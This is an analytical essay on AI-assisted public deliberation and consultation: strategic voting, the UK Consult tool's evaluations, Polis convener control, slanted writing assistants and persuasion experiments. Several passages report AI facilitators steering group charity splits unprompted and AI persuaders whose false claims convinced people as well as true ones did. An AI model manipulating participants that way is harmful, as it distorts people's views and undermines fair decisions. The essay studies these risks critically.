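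The lie could have backfired, however. If the two people in the first row had put C second instead of B, the same lie would have made C win, the liars' real last choice. Participants in the Habermas Machine don't see one another's opinions or rankings, so they would often have to guess how others would vote. This lack of information probably protects the result more than the voting rule does.

A voting method may resist manipulation if it is hard for voters to work out which lie to tell. *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison Between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (Parkes and Xia, 2012) compares two methods by how hard this is. Under the Schulze method, a single voter can quickly calculate whether a lie would make their favorite win. Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. The paper proves that calculating a successful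 lie under ranked pairs is NP-hard, which means no known procedure is fast for every large election. But this gives a small group little protection. Ranked pairs also elects B in the example above, and with three drafts a liar has only six rankings to try.

AI could make such calculations easier for ordinary participants. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a test of whether language models can find lies that benefit the liar in 600 small elections, but they haven't yet reported how any model performs.

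### When honesty is the best strategy

Some questions do have a rule that rewards honesty. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) compare the average with the median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. Suppose five residents are asked how much the county should spend on a park, and they want $2 million, $4 million, $5 million, $6 million and $8 million. Both the average and the median are $5 million. If the county uses the average, the resident who wants $8 million can get exactly that by claiming to want $23 million. The same lie would leave the median at $5 million. This resident can move the median only by naming a figure below $5 million, which would move it further from what they want.

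This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the options lie on a single scale and each resident prefers results closer to their own figure. A median would work for a budget or a speed limit, but group statements usually cover several connected issues. Suppose three residents each propose a number of bus routes, a cost per route and a total budget:

| Resident | Routes | Cost per route | Total |
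|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Second | 4 | $6 million | $24 million |
| Third | 6 | $3 million | $18 million |
| Median | 6 | $3 million | $20 million |

The medians are inconsistent even though each resident's own figures are consistent, because six routes at $3 million each cost $18 million. Somebody has to change one of the medians, and people could then misstate their views on one issue to affect the result on another.

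Dietrich and List prove that this problem arises whenever three or more issues constrain one another in this way. No rule can accept every consistent set of views, always give a consistent result, treat people equally, favor neither of two competing positions, and be impossible to manipulate. The theorem covers formal positions, not free text, so it doesn't apply directly to an AI mediator. But a mediator that turns conflicting opinions into one coherent statement has to make similar adjustments, and its rules for making them are harder to inspect.

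Another approach is to reward honesty. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) proposes scoring sources for reliability and including higher-scoring sources more often. Under certain conditions, a source then does best by reporting truthfully. This makes sense for factual claims, but two people who disagree about a casino can both be honest. A score that treated disagreement as unreliability would penalize the dissenters a deliberation is supposed to hear.

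### Opinions polished by AI

Participants who use a chatbot to express themselves may be sincere, and the help could make the process fairer to people whom the reward model would otherwise misread. Tessler and colleagues suggest an AI coach that asks participants questions and helps them state their position, though they warn that private coaching could manipulate people. An AI tool can add arguments its user never chose, as Philip Morris's tool did, and a busy participant may approve them without much thought.

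Participants can also use the same help to game the mediator. Tessler and colleagues note that anyone could build a version of the Habermas Machine from ordinary chatbots. A participant could invent four likely opponents, run 50 versions of their own opinion through the copy, and submit whichever moved the statement furthest toward their own view. The text might contain no commands or false claims, but it would still give that person more influence than a neighbor who wrote one paragraph in five minutes.

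A convener could reduce this advantage by offering everyone the same assistant, but couldn't stop people from using another one at home. Supervised writing sessions would prevent that, but they would remove much of the convenience that makes online deliberation attractive. *Habermolt* points out that participants also have to keep coming back as a discussion develops. Many will therefore want a chatbot's help even if they don't intend to manipulate anything.

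## What AI summaries of mass consultations leave out

Software that condenses thousands of comments can leave out an honest, well-written one, even if nobody intends this. The people who make the decision may see only the summary. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that the UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. They belong to the Incubator for AI, the government unit that built Consult, a tool for sorting such responses.

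Other public bodies have similar tools. The UK's Department for Transport developed one with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that it cuts the analysis from months to hours. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) report in *DOCKET* that at least seven US federal agencies use AI to help analyze public comments, but that researchers and policymakers lack systematic evaluations of AI in rulemaking. Consult is unusual because its makers have published several evaluations.

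### One comment's path through the pipeline

DSIT's *Consult*, a description of the tool by the UK's science and technology department, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food. The software might find themes such as "freedom of choice", "descriptive food labelling" and "making healthy food cheaper". Suppose a father responds that the ads don't bother him, but that his son is nearly blind and can't read how much sugar is in anything, so shops should provide the information as audio. A typical system would handle his comment in five steps:

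1. It splits the comment into separate points, one about ads and one about audio labels. The son's blindness, which explains the request, may end up attached to neither.
2. It looks for themes across all the responses. Hardly anyone else mentions audio, so it doesn't become a theme.
3. It assigns each point to the closest theme. The father's request goes under "descriptive food labelling".
4. It counts how many responses mention each theme, and finds 400 for labelling.
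5. It writes a summary, which reports that many people want more descriptive labels.

More words on the packet would not help the son. Each step was reasonable, and an auditor checking the father's comment would probably agree that it belonged under labelling. Consult assigns whole answers to one or more themes and leaves officials to write the summary, but it can lose the father's request in the same way.

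Some comments are lost before summarizing begins. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, but only about 71 percent were usable after processing, because the software couldn't reach some records or read some PDFs. The share was as low as 43 percent at one agency. Scanned letters are presumably more likely to be lost than comments typed into a web form.

Other views drop out at the end, because reports usually list only the most common themes. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for evidence. It asked people what they most wanted from the water system, and 361 of those who chose "other" explained their answer. The interim summary listed only the top three themes in these explanations, leaving out "holistic water management", which 10 percent of the 361 had mentioned.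 The final summary (Independent Water Commission, 2025), published seven weeks later, listed five themes, including that one.

### Where Scotland's missing themes went

Makinson and colleagues studied the use of Consult in a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. For each question, the tool generated a long list of themes and condensed it into a shorter one, which officials revised over several rounds. A language model then assigned the answers to these themes, and six reviewers checked every assignment.

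Consult and the reviewers could both label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered, or "No reason given" if it gave no clear reason. The reviewers used "Other" 793 times and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had apparently recorded some people with an unlisted reason as giving none. This is worse than leaving them out, because the report would then suggest that they hadn't thought about the question. The number of such errors is uncertain, since reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative answers and sometimes by mistake.

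The reviewers later found that the original long list of themes had covered most of the points they had labeled "Other". Those themes were lost while the Consult software condensed the list and officials edited it, and nobody could change the list after approving it. The reviewers advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more and edit them less. But some of their own edits were useful, such as splitting a theme about all the characteristics protected by equality law into a separate theme for each, which makes it easier to see what one group is worried about.

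In a later evaluation, the Incubator for AI gave an equivalent option, "None of the above", to the reviewers but not to Consult. The reviewers used it for 4.5 percent of the answers they checked, or about 3,200 of 70,738. The Incubator reasonably takes this as evidence that the list missed no common theme. In normal use, though, nobody will check every answer, and Consult would have no way to flag the ones that don't fit.

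### How closely Consult agrees with people

The evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of Consult's themes for an answer that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. The score is

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)

If a reviewer finds two themes in an answer and Consult finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The evaluators average the F1 scores over all the answers, so an average of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

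The figures for the water consultation come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Those for a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed answers, come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Two sets of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not measured |
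| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first round | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second round | 0.86 | Not measured |

The Incubator concludes that on disability benefits, Consult's labels matched reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, and two people who edit the same draft separately will usually differ more from each other than either does from the draft. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73 percent of answers. If two reviewers each did this independently, both would leave the same answer unchanged only 53 percent of the time. So Consult's higher score doesn't show that it labels answers better than a person starting from scratch. Reviewers also spent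 a median of 19 seconds on each answer, which makes it easy to accept the labels they were shown.

The campaign responses came through another website, and the Incubator evaluated them separately. Consult's score on them almost doubled between the two rounds. The Incubator calls this encouraging but doesn't explain the increase. The themes may have improved, or the reviewers may have become more willing to accept the tool's suggestions.

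The government's announcement about the water consultation makes another unfair comparison. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. Consult had two chances to find a match, while each expert group had only one. A third group of people who matched each of the others 55 percent of the time could match at least one of them up to 77.5 percent of the time. Compared with that group, Consult's lead would be perhaps 5 points instead of 28.

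The Incubator argues that policymakers care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts. In Scotland, Consult's rankings were similar to the reviewers' but not identical. On one question, Consult counted 318 mentions of its top theme and 277 of its second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329, which reversed the order. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. In the test on disability benefits, themes moved only half a place on average, but the test left out any theme with fewer than 5 percent of the answers to a question. For a question with 5,000 answers, Consult could have lost a concern shared by 249 people without affecting the result.

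Consult saves a lot of time and money, even after allowing for human checks. The government reports that the tool sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Conventional analysis can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Officials have also used Consult on a digital inclusion plan that drew 800 responses, but its use isn't yet routine. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) describes a waiting list in July 2026 and a full rollout across government planned for 2027.

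### What human analysts miss

Human analysts often draw up their list of themes from a sample, because reading everything twice would take too long. If 100 people out of 20,000 raise the same point and the analysts base their list on 200 responses, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of the 200 mentions it. Consult avoids this problem by using every response to generate its themes, although it can still drop the point when it condenses the list. The Scottish reviewers also thought the tool made them less likely to find only the themes they expected.

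Human reviewers are inconsistent too. Even after seeing the same suggestions from Consult, two reviewers gave identical labels to only 65 percent of the disability benefits answers. But one reviewer's mistakes affect only the responses that person reads, while a language model that misreads a dialect or a type of argument may do so in every response that contains it.

These comparisons all concern labels, and none tests whether officials working from AI-sorted themes summarize the responses more or less faithfully than officials who have read them. The closest evidence is the Habermas Machine experiment, where human and AI statements included the minority's view about equally well. But the human mediators were amateurs, and each had only a handful of opinions to summarize.

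### Whether people find their own view in a summary

Two officials can agree on a label that the person who wrote the comment would reject. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, therefore asked members of the public to judge AI summaries of written opinions. They collected opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 on each of ten questions on topics such as tariffs, refugees and tipping. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

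Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and balanced it was, and whether policymakers should use it. These people hadn't contributed to the summaries, so the ratings measure whether a summary of other people's opinions also covered theirs. Participants who noticed that a summary left out their own comment might rate it lower.

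Zhu and colleagues used the ratings to train a small model that predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's real ratings, where 1 would be perfect. That is too weak to tell whether a particular person would be satisfied, but more useful for comparing averages.

This model then scored summaries from 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores ranged only from 0.55 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini, or roughly 3.4 to 4.0 on the original five-point scale. Choosing a better model made less difference than one might expect, though developers have since released much stronger ones. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then leveled off.

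To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, but was only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten original questions. These scored 0.036 lower on average, while the gap for randomly chosen opinions was close to zero.

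Any summary that gives views space in proportion to their support will cover common views in more detail than rare ones, so some gap is unavoidable. The scoring model may also underrate how well a summary covers unusual opinions, because its training data contained fewer of them. The finding that minority views fare worse is consistent, but how much of the gap is unfair remains uncertain. Showing the summaries to people in the minority and asking what was missing would help settle this.

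The order of the comments seems to matter less. The paper's introduction lists sensitivity to order among the models' biases, but its own test doesn't support this. Two models summarized sets of 500 or 1,000 comments, and the summaries didn't consistently represent comments near the beginning better or worse than those near the end. Results might differ with other models or longer lists, but a convener can remove most of the risk by shuffling the comments and running the summary several times.

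### Procedure in place of experience

AI also affects what people submit when they ask a chatbot to write their comment. Spangher and colleagues asked five language models how 558 proposed US federal rules should change, and compared the answers with the public's comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one made by a person. The models imitated the style of real comments much better than the content, so their output could easily pass for public opinion.

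The researchers also sorted the claims by type. The results for GPT-5 Mini differ sharply from those for people:

| Share of claims that | GPT-5 Mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Draw on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Oppose the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Ask for a modification | 85.9% | 43.8% |

A nurse who opposes a staffing rule because of something that happened on a night shift could end up submitting a polite request for a longer compliance period. When the models addressed a point that people had raised, most agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labor unions. About three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'.

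Telling a model to write as a labor union changed its stance and produced more claims, but barely changed the kinds of argument it used. Giving GPT-5 facts drawn from other public comments helped somewhat more, raising the share of its claims that matched a human claim from 18 to 25 percent. Spangher and colleagues infer that the models lack information about what these groups care about, and that instructions can't make up for that lack. A person who gives a chatbot details of their own case may therefore get a much better comment than someone who only asks it to object to a rule.

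Spangher and colleagues argue that a summarizer with the same tendencies would give an agency the views of a typical lawyer, however many people had written in. This is plausible, but they tested models that wrote comments from scratch. A summarizer works from people's real comments, which should keep its output closer to what they said, though this experiment can't show how much closer.

### When a summary counts a campaign's mentions

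Counting mentions rewards whoever can generate the most of them. Suppose *N* ordinary responses arrive, a share *p* of them mention a theme, and a campaign wants to raise that share to *q*. If every campaign response mentions the theme, the campaign needs

*N*(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *q*)

responses. With 1,000 ordinary responses, 800 more would raise a theme from 10 to 50 percent. They would also dilute everything else. A concern that 6 percent of people had raised would fall to about 3 percent, which could push it off a list of leading themes. A campaign can therefore remove a rival view from the summary without ever arguing against it.

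Of the 50,114 responses to the water consultation, 48,345 came through campaigns run by four organizations. Two campaign surveys included some of the official questions, and the commission combined those answers with everyone else's. It separately described 970 letters based on a single template. As a result, a campaign that repeated the official questions and let supporters answer in their own words had far more effect on the percentages than one that sent identical letters. Policy experts individually read long submissions from regulators, water companies and charities.

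One question asked who should decide the water system's priorities. According to the Independent Water Commission's interim summary, 46 percent of the 14,756 answers mentioned the UK and Welsh governments. But 13,268 of the 14,756 came from a single campaign survey. If none of the other 1,488 answers mentioned the governments, the rate among the campaign's supporters would be 51 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 40 percent. Either is possible, so readers can learn almost nothing from the 46 percent figure about what anyone else thought.

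The commission disclosed these numbers, and there is no sign that the campaigns deceived anyone. They also may not have changed the overall picture much. Nationalization came up in 21 percent of answers to a follow-up question where the campaign supplied most of the responses, and in 19 and 23 percent of answers to two others with no campaign responses. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that people outside the campaign also called for nationalization.

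A convener could instead treat each campaign as one voice. Spangher and colleagues did something similar for their analysis, grouping near-identical comments and taking claims from representative ones. Clone-robust weighting is a more gradual version of this. Counting a campaign once suits US rulemaking fairly well, because courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments, and one well-argued comment can be significant. Agencies took wording directly from about 11 percent of the comments that Spangher and colleagues matched to provisions the agencies had modified.

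But this approach can silence ordinary people. In the largest water campaign, 98 percent of those who gave their role were members of the public, compared with 73 percent of those who responded directly. Without the campaigns, the commission would have had 1,769 responses, with companies, consultants and public bodies making up a larger share. A summary that lists themes without numbers also lets officials emphasize whichever themes they prefer.

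## How conveners, software makers and model owners can steer the result

An official can change what the public seems to want by leaving a theme out of a summary, without using any fake accounts. Identity checks can't prevent this kind of capture by insiders. They can show that each resident commented only once, but not why the convener chose the question, which comments a moderator deleted or what instructions the AI received.

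### What conveners control in a Polis conversation

Polis provides the best evidence on how much such choices matter, because many conveners publish their data. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected votes from 271 Polis conversations and closely analyzed 119 that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and voting lasted 11 days. Gelauff is affiliated with the Stanford center that promotes deliberative polling, a rival method, but did this work independently of it.

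The convener's influence starts with deciding who hears about the conversation. Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany, ran the largest one in 2018, when over 33,000 people answered a question about what it should stand for. It had asked its early supporters, so the result clearly didn't represent German public opinion. The same problem is much harder to see when a council advertises a consultation mainly in its own newsletter.

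Conveners also write opening statements, called seeds. They wrote a median of 23, and in the median conversation seeds made up about 18 percent of all statements by the end. In one conversation they made up 77 percent. A convener could use seeds to make people look more united than they are, but the data don't suggest this is common. Most voters agreed with 70 percent of the seeds, compared with 84 percent of participants' statements. This doesn't show that the seeds were balanced, because provocative seeds can still leave out an option the convener dislikes.

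Participants can add the missing option, but a moderator may reject it. Moderators rejected about 45 percent of participants' statements, although a few large conversations account for much of this and the share in a typical conversation was lower. Polis doesn't tell people whether a moderator has rejected their statement. Gelauff looked at 1,212 rejected statements that at least ten other people had already voted on. These had drawn 9 points less agreement than comparable statements, mostly because more people passed, not because more disagreed. We would expect this if moderators were removing confusing or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. But most rejected statements disappeared before ten people had voted on them, so we can't tell from this test why moderators removed them.

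In 61 percent of the conversations, the convener added statements after voting had started. This can be useful because Polis doesn't let anyone edit a statement, so the only way to fix a typo is to replace the statement. Adding statements late also lets a convener write them after seeing how people are voting.

Most participants see only some of the statements. When conveners let in many new ones, the median participant voted on 15 percent of those available, compared with 93 percent when the list was short and mostly fixed. People spent just under four minutes voting in both cases. A convener therefore has to choose between a short list, which gives the convener more control over the content, and a long one, which gives the software more control over which statements each person sees.

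Gelauff's study can't show what caused these patterns, and a single Slovak organization ran 22 of the 119 conversations. The collection also includes only conversations whose conveners made their data public, and someone who had rigged a consultation would have good reason to keep the data private.

### Opinion groups that outsiders can't reproduce

The makers of Polis have also shaped its results by limiting the software to between two and five opinion groups. Reports and news stories about a Polis conversation often lead with the number of groups. Because the minimum is two, a town that agrees on nearly everything will usually still appear divided.

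The groups also depend on the order in which votes arrive. Polis updates them while people are voting, and each update starts from the previous one. The published data contain only the final state, and Gelauff couldn't reconstruct the reported groups from it. Gelauff then calculated the number of groups again, using only the final votes:

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recalculated from the final votes |
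|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% of conversations | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two methods produced the same number of groups in 70 of the 112 conversations where Gelauff could compare them. In 33 others, the recalculation produced more groups. Neither number is necessarily right. Polis finds common ground by multiplying agreement across groups, so a different number of groups can change which statements rank highest.

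Nobody seems to have designed the software this way to favor a particular side. A programming error had a similar effect on what participants saw. Between March 2025 and July 2026, Polis showed people statements more or less at random instead of favoring those its formula ranked highly. The last days of Bowling Green's vote may have fallen within that period. The error may have made conversations fairer, since the formula favors statements that already have support, but participants didn't see the selection the makers intended. Gelauff could discover the error only because the code is public.

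Gelauff recommends that conveners do their own analysis after voting closes. That would probably give them a better picture of the votes, but it would also let them try several groupings and publish the one they like best.

### Writing assistants with a slant

An AI system that writes text can influence people more directly than software that sorts votes. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant biased for or against social media. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant's position. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

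*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two newer experiments with similar results. A total of 2,582 people wrote about social questions with a biased autocomplete tool, and their attitudes moved toward the tool's position. The questions included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell, told the magazine that few people realize AI is influencing them in this way.

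An assistant can also change what people write about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analyzed 1,290 sessions in which people wrote about social media with a positive assistant, a critical one or none. The positive assistant often suggested points about global connections, and the critical one suggested addiction, bullying and loneliness. These subjects then became more common in people's essays, though the essays didn't follow the suggestions exactly. The software that summarizes consultations counts themes, so an assistant could move loneliness up the list of public concerns without changing anybody's opinion of social media.

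Reading a slanted text can also change people's attitudes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary moved toward its position, and their attitudes changed more when the summary was at the top of the page. Reading an AI summary of a discussion before voting could influence participants in much the same way.

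If a convener offers every participant the same slanted assistant, it will push them all in the same direction. When participants use different chatbots, the chatbots' slants may partly cancel out.

### How far a slanted mediator could move people

Persuasion experiments give a rough idea of what a mediator could do if its owner wanted a particular result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 19,000 text conversations, most about UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved people's views by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them by about 13. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

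AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

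A convener could therefore reduce the risk by limiting how much a mediator writes. The Habermas Machine has less opportunity to persuade participants than these chatbots did, because participants read and rank its statements instead of talking with it. A chatbot that coaches participants privately has much more opportunity to persuade them than the Habermas Machine does.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden slant could change people's opinions. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved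 opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the open conversation had about ten times as much effect (0.36 compared with 0.034).

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world. This is a good reason to worry less about ordinary chatbot use, but it is less reassuring about deliberation, where people have already agreed to spend time on one political subject and a slanted mediator wouldn't have to wait for someone to bring it up.

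So a mediator could probably move people by more than 1 point, but probably by less than 21, because it couldn't argue openly for one side without revealing its bias. In a citizens' assembly of 100 people, those figures amount to 1 and 21 votes. Neither experiment tested a group where other participants could object to what the AI said.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help protect an election if a campaign had used AI long before the vote, but it protects a deliberation much less, because conveners usually record people's views at the end.

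Warnings offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings reduced AI's persuasive effect by about 2 points, from roughly 8 without a warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were also harder to persuade when they learned that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. But participants won't hear that a mediator is slanted from a convener who slanted it secretly or doesn't know about the slant. Labeling text as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive.

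The choice of model also matters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least. The experiments tested how well the models argue, so they don't show which way a model leans when nobody has told it to take a side. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's owner can also decide which positions it will argue for. If a model helped residents write in favor of a new data center but refused to help its opponents, the supporters would send in better comments.

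### A facilitator that moved money between charities

AI can steer a group even when nobody has asked it to. In the charity experiment from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, groups of three had five minutes to talk before each person proposed a split among three charities. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less from groups with one type of AI facilitator than from groups without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less from groups with another type, which mainly summarized the discussion.

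In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated a split that one participant had proposed, even if it was unusual. Hearing it again from an apparently neutral source may have made it seem like the natural starting point, which could explain the two shifts. They are unlikely to be due to chance, even with nine charities compared, because each had a p-value below 0.001. But the researchers hadn't planned to look for them, so someone should repeat the experiment.

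In a related experiment with three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, about five times as much as the three human participants combined. Participants preferred both models to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. If longer contributions are also more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a convener who chooses the most popular facilitator may also be choosing one of the most influential.

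The table compares these results, although they use different measures:

| Experiment | What the AI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a position in one conversation | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, falling to 1.9 months later |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly over eight weeks | 1 percentage point |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | 21 percentage points |
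| Parisi and colleagues | Facilitated a five-minute group discussion | Up to 5.5 percentage points of a charity budget |

A convener could also exploit accidental steering. A city could test several facilitators in advance, choose the one that tended to produce the budget it wanted, and say, perhaps truthfully, that participants liked that facilitator best.

### When rewording a question changes the decision

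Wording the AI's instructions is another way to choose a result. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five AI agents that debated 12 policy scenarios over 20 rounds. They set up the software so that running the same text twice gave exactly the same result. They then prepared 19 other versions of each scenario, with the same facts and options but different phrasing or formatting. These changes often altered the committee's final decision.

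The agents' decisions often depended less on the wording when each agent gave one independent judgment instead of debating. Limiting how many earlier arguments the agents could remember also reduced this dependence, which suggests that small differences grow as the agents keep responding to one another.

A convener could exploit this by trying many wordings. Suppose one wording in ten leads to the decision the convener wants. If the wordings behave independently, a convener who tries 20 has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that works. The convener could then publish the exact wording, and anyone who repeated the run would get the same decision. With commercial models, the convener might not need to change the wording, because identical runs often gave different results despite settings meant to remove randomness.

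These committees debated a scenario instead of summarizing what people had written. Summarizing real comments should limit how far a mediator's output can drift, but Shimao and colleagues didn't test this.

### AI delegates and the company behind the model

Model owners would have the most power if AI agents took part in deliberations in people's place. On the public platform *Habermolt*, an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then joins deliberations on its own, where it writes an opinion for the user and ranks the proposed group statements. The user may not know about the deliberation. When the researchers wrote their report, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions.

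The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means essentially identical, opinions within a deliberation averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them on their own and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions started with the same four words. Agents that knew more about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

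The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, so the exact gap is uncertain. The gap probably exists because agents give the model's usual answer when they lack information about their users' views. Switching to another model may not help much, because agents that users ran outside the platform, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another.

If agents fall back on a model's usual answer when they lack information about their users' views, the model's owner could control a large bloc of votes. Suppose 1,000 residents send agents to a deliberation about a new highway, and 600 of the agents have no information about their users' views on roads. If all 600 give the model's usual answer, that answer wins whatever the other 400 residents want. An update that changed the usual answer could reverse the result. Every agent would still represent a real, verified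 person, so no identity check would detect a problem.

Users of *Habermolt* can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The platform sends each user a weekly email about one thing their agent has done, but another AI model chooses what to include. If a user corrects the agent's picture of them, the correction affects only the agent's future opinions.

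An agent's instructions can also steer people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes the instructions for agents that talk with participants. The instructions forbid manipulation, deception and threats, and give the agent a private scratchpad for making plans. The prohibitions are sensible, but participants normally see only an agent's messages, so they couldn't easily tell if another convener had left out the ban on deception.

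### Companies that consult the public about their own products

A convener with a stake in the answer has a reason to use these opportunities. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used Polis to ask a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI chatbot should follow. It called the project Collective Constitutional AI, because it trains its models on a written set of principles called a constitution. Anthropic and its partner, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, chose the question, wrote the seeds and moderated the statements. They asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build more powerful ones.

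Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles. In 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. So the public changed the product, but the company decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

More recently, the Stanford center that Fishkin directs worked with large technology companies to hold a forum on AI agents, a product such companies sell. The forum used the center's own AI-assisted platform. Involving a university is better than letting a company run everything itself, but the center has its own interest in the forum's success, because Fishkin owns the "deliberative polling" trademark and has co-written research in favor of AI-assisted moderation. Unless companies commit beforehand to act on what people say, they can publicize the findings they like and ignore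 the rest.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's program on democratic input in 2023, has said that such companies' incentives are "completely misaligned with the common good." These companies can still learn from asking the public, because people who use a chatbot know things about it that its makers don't. But a company's own consultation is weak evidence that the public approves of what the company is doing.

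Public bodies can promote a product too, sometimes through the format of the event. At the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, a virtual-reality artist appeared as an avatar and told participants that these worlds were places where people could be truly equal. The organizers also gave participants headsets so they could discuss the regulation of virtual worlds inside one. Observers thought the headsets added nothing to the discussion and made it harder for people less comfortable with technology.

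### Does AI take the politics out of participation?

Palomo Hernández and other critics don't think better safeguards would solve the underlying problem. They argue that people who promote AI for deliberation treat the difficulties of deliberation as technical ones, such as cost, bias or the number of participants. In their view, this distracts from the conflict in politics between groups with opposing interests. A union or social movement can press a demand for years, but a minipublic brings people together as individuals and then disbands, so nobody may be left to fight for its recommendations. Participants are even more isolated if an AI mediator keeps them apart during the deliberation.

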